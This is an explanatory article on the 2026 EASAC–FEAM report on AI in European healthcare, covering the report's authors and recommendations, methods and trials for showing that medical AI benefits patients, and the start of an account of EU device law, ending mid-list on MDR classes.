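# The EASAC–FEAM report "AI in European Healthcare" and its policy recommendations

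## What the report is, who wrote it and what it asks for

*AI in European Healthcare* is a report on how the European Union should evaluate, regulate and introduce artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. Its subtitle is *Policy Recommendations for Optimising Added Value and Safe, Ethical, and Inclusive Adoption*. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC), through which national science academies advise EU policymakers, and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM) published it jointly on 30 September 2026. The two federations want health systems to treat AI like any other healthcare measure, by proving that it benefits patients, understanding its risks and monitoring it for as long as it is in use. "Added value" means the improvement an AI system brings to patients and health systems compared with care without it, minus harms and costs.

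### Medical AI and how far it has spread

In a policy paper, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2024) divides hospital AI software into administrative tools, such as speech-to-text and scheduling programs, and tools that support decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

Image analysis belongs to the clinical group. Software can mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram before the radiologist opens it, and MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, describes programs that do this in seconds. Risk prediction and decision support more often work from numbers. A program might read a ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alert the nurse when the pattern resembles that of earlier patients who then got worse. Note-taking software listens to a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Patient chatbots answer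 questions in everyday language, such as whether to skip breakfast before a blood test. Administrative and clinical tools are not fully separate, since a note-taking program that writes down the wrong dose can also harm a patient.

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) expects AI to bring faster diagnoses, more personalised treatment and better use of staff and supplies. It also lists risks, including errors in diagnosis or triage, misuse of sensitive health data, and unclear liability when something goes wrong.

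*Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), from the World Health Organization's European office (WHO/Europe), assesses the 27 EU states using a survey from 2024–2025. According to NDTV, which carried a news agency's summary of the findings, 74% of EU countries use AI-assisted diagnostics and 63% use chatbots to support patients. These are shares of countries (20 and 17 states), so Malta counts as much as Germany, and they don't show how many hospitals or doctors use the tools. WHO/Europe finished collecting the data in March 2025, a year and a half before the academies launched their report, so the true numbers are probably higher by now.

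The second figure comes from a European Commission study of March 2026. European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026) reports that 94% of healthcare providers in the study said they already use AI or plan to adopt it. "Providers" here are organisations that deliver care, so the figure is closer to what patients encounter. (EU law on AI uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.) But in the 94%, a hospital that hopes to buy its first program next year counts the same as one that has run several for years. The study also contains a projection that the EU digital health market will grow from €11 billion in 2023 to €61.2 billion by 2035, or about 15% a year. That market is wider than AI, so the projection is weak evidence about AI specifically.

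An earlier, less optimistic study for the Commission found that clinics were slow to deploy AI even though tools were on the market, according to a summary by EP PerMed, a European partnership for personalised medicine. The reasons included data problems, legal complexity, organisation and culture. The findings are compatible, because most countries have some medical AI and most hospitals want it, but routine use in patient care may still be patchy.

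### The two federations and the weight of their advice

Leaders of Europe's academies founded EASAC in 2001 at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. It has 29 members: the national science academies of the EU states, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, plus the pan-European Academia Europaea. Most of its money comes from members' annual contributions, and EASAC says the experts who write its reports work for free. FEAM is EASAC's medical counterpart. According to Universitaire Stichting's *Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM)*, FEAM's members are 23 national academies of medicine, pharmacy and veterinary science, some of them medical divisions of broader academies.

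Nobody applies directly to write an EASAC report. In its guide to governance and operations, EASAC (2026) sets out the route:

- A steering panel of scientists scopes a project and recommends it to the Council, on which every member academy has a seat.
- Once the Council approves, the academies nominate experts. FEAM, which has observer status on the Council, can nominate them too.
- The programme director and the chairs of the steering panel draw up a shortlist, looking for expertise and for a balance of disciplines and sectors. EASAC's Board endorses the final composition, and members file declarations of interest.
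- The working group usually meets three or four times, typically once in person, and does the rest electronically.
- Peer reviewers examine the draft. It becomes a formal EASAC document only when the member academies have endorsed it.

The Czech Academy of Sciences' *EASAC call for nomination of expert* (2024) records the start of this process for the healthcare report. It went out on 4 June 2024 and gave the academy's institutes until 17 June to propose an expert, with a CV and a letter from the institute's director. The fields it listed included medical ethics, data protection law, patient advocacy, surgery, radiology, machine learning, surgical robots and electronic health records.

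Endorsement makes a report the common position of the academies rather than the opinion of a few experts, but the recommendations are not legally binding on the Commission, the Parliament or the member states. The report was also not produced through the Scientific Advice Mechanism, the EU's official channel for scientific advice. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, a consortium of academy networks reviews the evidence for the mechanism, and seven chief scientific advisors use those reviews to make policy recommendations. FEAM belongs to that consortium, but it wrote this report with EASAC on the academies' own initiative. Any influence the report has will come from its authors' reputation and from persistence. EASAC encourages its academies to check what a report has changed after six, 12 and 24 months, which puts the first check on this one at the end of March 2027.

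### The working group and the launch

According to FEAM (2026), the idea for the report goes back to a joint scoping paper from January 2023, which was presented at a conference in Sweden that May. A working group of 22 began work on the report itself in 2024.

André Knottnerus co-chaired it for EASAC, where he also co-chairs the steering panel on biosciences and public health. FEAM's co-chair was its vice-president Luis Martí-Bonmatí, a radiologist who directs medical imaging at La Fe hospital in Spain. He is also scientific director of EUCAIM, an EU-funded network that gives researchers and companies access to cancer images for training and testing AI. He therefore knows the practical difficulties at first hand and has a professional interest in some of the report's recommendations, above all sharing health data across borders.

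The other 20 members come from 19 countries, according to the list on EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare* project page. Six are from outside the EU: two from the United Kingdom and one each from Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Serbia. One of the six, Alison Noble, is a professor of biomedical engineering at Oxford and Foreign Secretary of the Royal Society, according to EASAC's interview *Collaboration between human expertise and AI*. FEAM's list also has 22 names and differs only in including FEAM's executive director, Louise Abboud, instead of Rui Nunes of Portugal.

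The members disagreed on some points. In Europa Press' *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026), a Spanish news agency report, Martí-Bonmatí said the hardest task was writing concrete recommendations that made sense in 29 national health systems with different funding, rules and levels of digitalisation. The most disputed point was perhaps the balance between regulation and innovation. Everyone accepted that high-risk medical AI needs strict human oversight, but knew that overly rigid rules keep useful tools away from patients. The group also argued over how far to demand common data standards from countries that each run their own health system. These disputes may explain why much of what the group agreed on is worded so generally.

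EASAC and FEAM presented the report in Brussels on the afternoon of 30 September 2026, with two 40-minute panel discussions moderated by the co-chairs. The first panel covered regulation, validation and accountability. Its speakers were two Commission officials, Anca Scortariu of the EU AI Office and Andreia M. Oliveira of the health department, and Miikka Korja and Eva Fialová of the working group. The second covered implementation, trust and equity. Sascha Marschang of the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation and Bianca Pop of the European Patients' Forum joined working-group members Christian Lovis and David Ríos Insua, a Spanish mathematician who had worked on safety and security for the report. The programme lists no speaker representing a company that makes medical AI.

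### The central demand and the reason for urgency

The report's central demand is that AI be held to the same standards as other medical measures. EASAC's launch notice, *"AI in European Healthcare" Report Launched*, lists these as proven benefits, understood risks and continuous monitoring of performance. In its summary, FEAM makes the same demand and adds that technical accuracy is not enough to help patients. A program may read scans correctly without changing patients' outcomes.

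Martí-Bonmatí described the report's position on AI to Europa Press as "deliberately balanced", because whether a system is beneficial depends entirely on how people develop, validate, introduce and govern it.

At the launch, Knottnerus said "Now is the time to act" if people want to entrust their health to AI. He argued that AI is reaching both clinical and administrative work before many health systems can assess it independently, set rules for it and monitor it. The adoption figures support only part of this argument. They show that AI has reached most EU countries, but each is a snapshot and gives little indication of how fast AI is spreading. They also don't show how many of the systems in use have been independently evaluated, which is what matters for his argument. ICT&health's *EU sees AI in healthcare gain momentum, but also issues a warning* reports the same message from Brussels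 and international organisations, that the technology is outpacing governance and skills.

Medical AI does not arrive in a legal vacuum. Four EU laws matter most:

- The **AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and sets duties according to the risk that a system poses.
- The **Medical Devices Regulation** (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, governs medical devices, including software with a medical purpose.
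- The **General Data Protection Regulation** (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data.
- The **European Health Data Space** (EHDS) is the EU law on access to and sharing of electronic health data.

The academies consider the AI Act and the EHDS an important foundation but find gaps in how they apply to healthcare in practice. They also want the four laws to work together better.

### Three calls and ten recommendations

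EASAC and FEAM condense the report into three calls to policymakers.

The first recommendation is to regulate proactively, which means thinking about long-term consequences and settling responsibilities before hospitals start using a system. The launch notice bases this on the claim that the AI Act classifies the health sector as high-risk. This is imprecise, because the Act classifies particular systems and uses, and much hospital software falls outside its high-risk category.

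The second call concerns equity and trust. AI can widen existing gaps between the sexes, between ethnic groups, and between rich and poor patients and countries. The academies therefore ask for equitable access, public participation, and openness about how AI works and about its environmental footprint. FEAM adds "sovereignty" to this list, presumably a reference to Martí-Bonmatí's warning that health systems must not become dependent on individual technology companies.

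The third call is for the EU to coordinate by harmonising standards, making it easier to exchange anonymised data across borders, and overseeing AI jointly.

The ten recommendations turn these calls into tasks:

1. Require open evaluation of what AI adds, before and after deployment, counting health outcomes, safety, security, equity, quality of life and cost.
2. Write EU-wide guidelines on responsible use, covering bias, sound study methods and whether results hold in other hospitals and populations.
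3. Extend ethical principles to effects on society, on other parts of the world and on future generations.
4. Remove practical obstacles by connecting IT systems, aligning national rules, training staff and fitting tools into daily work.
5. Move towards a learning health system, one that routinely uses data from care to improve later care.
6. Reward the sharing of health data across borders, with common standards and strong privacy safeguards.
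7. Pay for training for clinicians, developers and decision-makers.
8. Involve patients and the public in design, tell people when AI is in use, and give them accessible ways to seek redress.
9. Set research priorities, among them transparency, bias, clinical validation and long-term effects on health systems.
10. Make clear who is accountable for AI, and have independent bodies monitor it, audit it and see that faults are put right.

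The launch notice mentions two more proposals alongside the ten. The academies want developers to test AI in regulatory sandboxes before wider use. These are supervised, time-limited settings in which regulators also learn how to apply the rules. The academies also want research funding for methods that give reliable results from smaller, carefully selected datasets. They address all these proposals to the people implementing the AI Act and the EHDS, to those negotiating pending EU legislation, and to the Commission, which is planning its own initiative on AI in healthcare.

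## How to show that a medical AI system benefits patients

EASAC's launch notice has only a couple of lines on each of the first two recommendations, which are compulsory evaluation of AI's "net benefit" and EU-wide guidelines for such studies. The notice does not specify who would carry out the evaluations, who would pay for them or how much benefit is enough. The full report examines randomised and pragmatic trial designs, according to Academia Europaea's invitation to members, *Launch event of the new EASAC-FEAM Report*. At the launch, Martí-Bonmatí asked for "clear specifications for demonstrating real clinical benefit across different populations and settings".

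Developers gather evidence about medical AI in steps, and each step takes more work than the one before. They can measure a program's accuracy on stored data in an afternoon. They can then repeat the test with data from other hospitals, study how clinicians use the output, follow what happens to patients, and finally compare the health gained with the money spent. Success at one step makes success at the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Several well-run studies have found that AI that did well at one step had disappointing results at the next.

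### Accuracy on stored data

In the simplest test, developers run a program on old scans or records for which doctors already know the right answer. The developers then measure the program's **sensitivity**, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its **specificity**, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

Suppose 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 60 of them have cancer. The program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

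| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| No alarm | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The program finds 54 cancers and misses six. It also raises 497 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten (54 of 551) is a real cancer. Most alarms are false, even though both percentages are high, because healthy people outnumber sick ones by 166 to one here and the program wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people.

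Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less useful. This program is right 95% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.4% of the time while missing every cancer.

Most programs produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off at which the program raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms among healthy people. Researchers often summarise performance over all possible cut-offs as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program gives 1. The AUC does not show whether catching 54 cancers justifies 497 false alarms.

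Decision-curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, tackles that trade-off directly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

TP is the number of true positives (54), FP the number of false positives (497) and n the number of people (10,000). The threshold p is the lowest risk of cancer at which a person would agree to further tests. Someone with a threshold of 2% accepts 49 needless investigations for every cancer found, so they consider a false alarm 1/49 as bad as finding a cancer is good. This weight equals p/(1−p). At p = 2%, the program's net benefit is 0.0054 − 0.0497 × 0.0204, or about 0.0044, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers in 10,000 people with no false alarms.

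The program's net benefit has to be compared with that of the alternatives. Investigating nobody has a net benefit of zero. At p = 2%, investigating all 10,000 people has a net benefit of about −0.014, because 9,940 of the investigations are needless, so the program is better than either alternative. But for someone who wants further tests only at a risk of 10%, each false alarm weighs 1/9 as much as a found cancer. The program's net benefit then falls just below zero, so that person would be slightly better off without it. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of p, so that readers with different attitudes to false alarms can find the result that applies to them.

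The academies' "net benefit" is broader than the formula's and covers everything on their list, from safety to cost. The formula counts every cancer found as a benefit, whether or not finding it helped the patient, and leaves out the price. It also doesn't show differences between groups of patients unless researchers calculate it for each group separately. No comparable formula exists for the broader version, because it would require agreement on how to weigh, say, a missed cancer against a widening gap between rich and poor patients. EASAC lists the components without weights, so in practice an evaluator would probably have to report them side by side and leave the weighing to whoever decides on the purchase.

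### Accuracy in other hospitals

A program that does well on data from the hospital where its developers trained it may do worse elsewhere, since other hospitals have different scanners, patients and record-keeping practices. Researchers check whether it also works elsewhere (its external validity) by testing it on data from places that supplied none of its training data.

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of alarms that are real can change with how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose a hospital uses the program from the example on patients whom family doctors have referred with symptoms, and 600 of 10,000 have cancer instead of 60. The program now raises 540 true alarms and 470 false ones, so more than half are real. If a hospital buys a program because of its results in a specialist clinic and then uses it for mass screening, a smaller share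 of the alarms will be real, and staff may soon stop paying attention to them.

In mammography, where this kind of testing is well advanced, programs from different makers now perform almost identically. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUC of 0.928 for version 2.1 of one commercial program. On data from Norway's screening programme, two competing products reached 0.928 and 0.921, and a model that researchers trained on Norwegian data reached 0.925. The paper suggests that accuracy may have reached a ceiling and that the remaining task is to find the best way to combine AI with radiologists. If so, further studies of accuracy alone will add little in mammography.

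Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also go wrong when only the wording changes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real written consultations in which American generalists asked specialists for advice. Physicians then made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the treatment, and every model did worse on these variants.

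The specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, so the researchers could grade mistakes by severity. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed, which are harder for a busy doctor to spot than a wrong drug. Clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering did better than general-purpose models. The cases come from one academic medical centre in the United States, so rates at European hospitals may differ. Experts also judged the potential for harm from written plans, not from actual injuries to patients.

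### What people do with the output

The largest drop from one step to the next occurred when members of the public asked chatbots for medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a study in which 1,298 adults in the UK responded to written scenarios, from a set of ten, as if they had fallen ill at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

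On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that users did not get. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, blames inaccurate and inconsistent information from the chatbots. The models' higher scores without users suggest that much of the problem lay in the conversation, for example in what people told the chatbot and which parts of its answer they used.

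All three models are old. Newer ones might do better, but there is only weak evidence that newer versions of ChatGPT gave better advice on when to seek care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, running each case ten times per model. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although reasoning models such as o4-mini had improved at recognising when people could safely look after themselves. Those models are also out of date, and no patients took part, so neither study shows how people would fare with the chatbots of late 2026.

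Doctors benefit more from AI. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalists each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they chose. Plans scored higher in both arms that allowed AI. The doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone, because they often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. If they had included those suggestions, doctors with AI would have scored higher than either alone. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. They also gained more than the comparison by arm shows, though part of that difference may be due to which doctors choose to use AI.

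In real clinics, staff also adopt some of the bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes between July and September 2024. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Physician reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%), and in 67 of these it ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their first notes. By that count the tool did more good than harm, but the review had no control group and was based on notes rather than patients' health outcomes.

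### Randomised trials and what they measure

To find out whether patients do better with AI, researchers need a fair comparison. In a **randomised trial**, they randomly assign patients to care with or without AI. The two groups are then similar on average in age, illness and even traits nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes comes from either the AI or chance. Statisticians express the uncertainty due to chance as a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

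Randomising individual patients can be less reliable for testing AI that advises clinicians than for testing a pill, because a doctor may remember good advice about one patient when treating another in the group without AI. A **cluster-randomised trial** avoids this by assigning all the patients of a clinician, ward or hospital to the same group. It needs more patients, because those treated by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information.

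A **pragmatic trial** tests the AI in ordinary care, with ordinary patients and with staff who are free to ignore its advice. It shows the results a health system would get in practice. If they are disappointing, though, it may be unclear whether the advice was bad or staff didn't follow it.

The choice of comparison matters as much. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used the Google Health app to compare two AI agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot given minimal instructions. Because all three groups used AI, such a trial can show which AI is better designed but not whether patients are better off than without AI, which is what the academies mean by added value.

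Researchers must also decide what to measure. Measures clearly traceable to the AI, such as the quality of a note, often matter little to patients, while deaths matter a great deal but also depend on many other factors (*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, 2026).

#### The MASAI mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds that the evidence that AI improves diagnosis is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, the two image-based tasks it surveys that have been tested in randomised trials. The best-known trial is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

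Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7) first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

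The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and the radiologists overlooked some of them at screening. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher than without AI.

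There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its aim. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the counts (82 against 93) but is too strong a conclusion. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these figures only as description.

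The case for AI is stronger on detection and workload. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. At an interim check on the first 80,033 women, the difference in detection could still have been due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, which is higher than in the worked example and would reduce the false alarms there from 497 to 149.

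Detecting more cancers doesn't always benefit patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity doesn't reveal this overdiagnosis, since detecting a harmless cancer counts as a success. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel regards the extra cancers detected as a genuine benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but AI led to about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these cases apart, and the published results don't include deaths from breast cancer. MASAI does show that a health system short of radiologists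 can cut their reading workload by almost half without any sign of missing more cancers.

#### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The most informative trial of a language model in everyday care found no clear effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Their electronic record system included AI Consult, a tool that ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It checked the notes as the clinical officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinical officer did not have to follow.

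The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Interviewers phoned the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. A panel of family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received a wrong prescription.

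Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result favours AI while the raw one does not, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The busiest clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without. The absolute effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

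The notes did improve. Reviewers who read 2,000 of them found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in the same network, similarly reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over 39,849 visits with a nearly identical tool. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. The earlier study's results alone would have given good reason to expect healthier patients.

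Several things may explain why better notes did not visibly lead to better health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so with a failure rate of 2% there was little to improve. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious. The clinical officers often didn't take the advice, either. When experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, they rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases.

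The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. According to the researchers, a trial that could detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients. This is a serious problem for the academies' first recommendation. Hardly any developer could meet a requirement to prove that a general-purpose assistant for family doctors improves health outcomes, but if regulators accepted better notes instead, they would approve tools that may do nothing for patients. Agweyu and colleagues do not say which outcome such a tool should be judged on, and an EU-wide guideline would have to specify one.

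### What the benefit costs

A tool can improve health and still be a bad purchase if the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Health economists usually measure the gain in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year with illness counts for less. They divide the extra cost by the QALYs gained. If a hypothetical program added €3 to the cost of each screening and gained three QALYs over 10,000 people, the extra cost would be €30,000, or €10,000 per QALY. A health system can compare that figure with what it pays per QALY for a new drug.

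Trials of medical AI have so far produced only parts of this calculation. In Kenya, running the language model cost four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. However, the researchers calculated this saving only after the trial, and they caution that the full cost of owning such a system is higher, since it would include expenses such as staff training, technical support and integration with the record system.

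The 44% cut in reading in MASAI saves time, but it saves money only if hospitals employ fewer radiologists or give them other useful work. The price of the software and the cost of treating the additional cancers reduce any saving. The result will also vary by country, because an hour of a radiologist's time costs far more in some EU states than in others. EU guidelines could standardise the calculation, but each health system would have to use its own prices.

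The academies also want the guidelines to cover environmental impact. At a minimum, that would mean reporting the energy used per scan or consultation so that buyers can compare products.

### Slow trials and fast software

Many developers and some doctors object that trials take too long for a technology that changes every few months. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then Transpara had gone from version 1.7 to at least version 2.1. The Kenyan trial was much quicker, but its results still came out 11 months after the last patient enrolled, when GPT-4o was no longer a leading model. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. If a tool works, patients who go without it during the trial also lose out.

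Software can change during a trial too. Researchers can freeze the version so that the result applies to a single product, but that product may be obsolete by the time they publish. If they allow updates, the result is an average over several versions, one of which may have been worse than the others. Researchers usually compromise by deciding in advance which changes to allow and recording which version each patient's clinician used. The Kenyan team specified the model release and kept its instructions to the model under version control. This may be harder for a hospital that rents a language model from an outside company, because the company can withdraw the old version.

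An update does not always require a new trial. A cheaper option is to compare the two versions on stored mammograms, as was done for Transpara 1.7 and 2.1. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5%, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the old version. The newer version was therefore better at spotting cancers that radiologists find anyway, but no better at spotting the ones they miss. Since it was not worse overall, MASAI's results probably still hold for version 2.1, but the comparison gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers. It also can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores.

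Supporters of trials have three main answers to the objection. One is that pragmatic designs can be fast. The Kenyan researchers enrolled almost 10,000 patients in 12 weeks because the tool already ran inside the record system and the outcome took only two weeks to measure. No design would have made MASAI that fast, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

Another approach is to start with small studies and widen use only after good results. Google has partly followed this approach with AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested it in a primary care clinic, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care with its help against usual care in a randomised trial. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of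 AMIE in a primary care clinic, apparently the same feasibility study, which Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. A feasibility study can show that a tool is practical to use in a clinic and can reveal obvious dangers, but a larger trial would need to test the hypothesis that AMIE improves the relationship between patients and doctors.

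British institutions are looking for similar shortcuts. In September 2026, a national commission recommended faster access with "proportionate safeguards", according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (Latest Health News, 2026). *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes how the Health Foundation, a British charity, is working with interested parties on quicker ways to evaluate AI tools.

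The third answer is to gather evidence while a tool is in use, which is also what the academies mean by evaluation "after deployment". Breast screening again offers the best example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers AI in Germany's screening programme, and the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel cites two studies without randomisation in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. That is the same direction as in MASAI, although a smaller rise. The agreement is reassuring, because such studies are open to a bias that randomisation removes: the radiologists or clinics that take up AI early may differ from the rest. For that reason data from routine use are better at confirming or correcting a trial than at replacing one. (How to monitor a tool after approval is a subject of its own.)

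A five-year trial for every version of every program is indeed out of the question, but the objection's assumption that better models will make up for missing trials is weaker. In the British chatbot study, the study by Wu and colleagues and the Kenyan clinics, people failed to take up much of the good advice that the AI already gave. A more capable model doesn't necessarily change that, and only a study with real users can show whether it does.

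### An existing model for EU-wide guidelines

The authors of EU-wide guidelines could start from FUTURE-AI, a guideline that an international group of 117 experts published in the *BMJ* in February 2025. Martí-Bonmatí was one of them, so it's no surprise that the academies' second recommendation covers some of the same ground. The name is an acronym of six principles:

- **Fairness:** the tool works equally well for different groups of patients.
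- **Universality:** it works outside the hospital where its developers built it.
- **Traceability:** the developers document how they made it, and users can log and audit what it does.
- **Usability:** it fits the needs of the people who use it and brings a clinical benefit.
- **Robustness:** it copes with the variation in real data, such as images from different scanners.
- **Explainability:** users can get a meaningful account of how it reached a result, where they need one.

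The group turned these into 30 recommended practices, covering everything from the first design to monitoring in use. Under universality, for example, developers should define where they intend the tool to work, test it at several outside sites, and check it again at the hospital that wants to use it. The testing at outside sites is the second step of the evidence described above. Under usability, they should evaluate clinical benefit and safety with real users. The recommendations are more demanding for tools that are ready for use than for early research prototypes, which is a sensible way to avoid overburdening small projects.

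FUTURE-AI covers method, bias and external validity well, but its six principles do not include cost-effectiveness or environmental impact, which the academies also want assessed. It is voluntary, and it is based on expert consensus rather than evidence that tools built this way help patients more. Researchers who run a trial can use the reporting standard CONSORT-AI, as Agweyu and colleagues did. It requires researchers to state which version of the software they tested.

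Neither document settles which tools need a randomised trial and which need less evidence. A scheduling program probably doesn't need a trial, but a program that determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram needed one with more than 100,000 women. Most medical AI falls between these two cases, and EU guidelines would be most useful if they set out the minimum evidence and the outcome to measure for each type of tool.

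## How EU law decides which medical AI may be sold

Guidelines such as FUTURE-AI are voluntary, but developers must follow the law. Two EU laws matter most for selling medical AI. The MDR covers whether a medical device is safe and does what its manufacturer claims. The AI Act covers dangers specific to AI, such as biased training data, in every sector. Many medical AI products fall under both.

The academies want these two laws to work together better, along with the GDPR and the EHDS, but EASAC's launch notice doesn't specify how. The EU could keep both laws in force for medical devices and align the paperwork, or exempt devices from most of the AI Act and add AI rules to the MDR. EU legislators are debating this choice, and the academies' wording is compatible with either option.

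Suppose a company has developed a program that marks suspicious nodules on CT scans of the lungs. Nodules are small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancer.

### The lung program under the MDR

Software is a medical device under EU law if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The **intended purpose** is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. The lung program qualifies, but the same code would not if the company sold it only for counting nodules in a research archive. Because advertising counts, a company that promotes its product as a cancer detector on its website can't avoid medical device rules by calling it an image organiser in the manual.

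The intended purpose then determines the **device class**. The MDR has four classes, and its Rule 11 sorts software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause:

- **Class III:** software that informs diagnosis or treatment, if the decision could cause death or irreversible damage to health.
- **Class IIb:** software that informs diagnosis or treatment, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention. Programs that monitor vital signs also belong here if a change could mean immediate danger.
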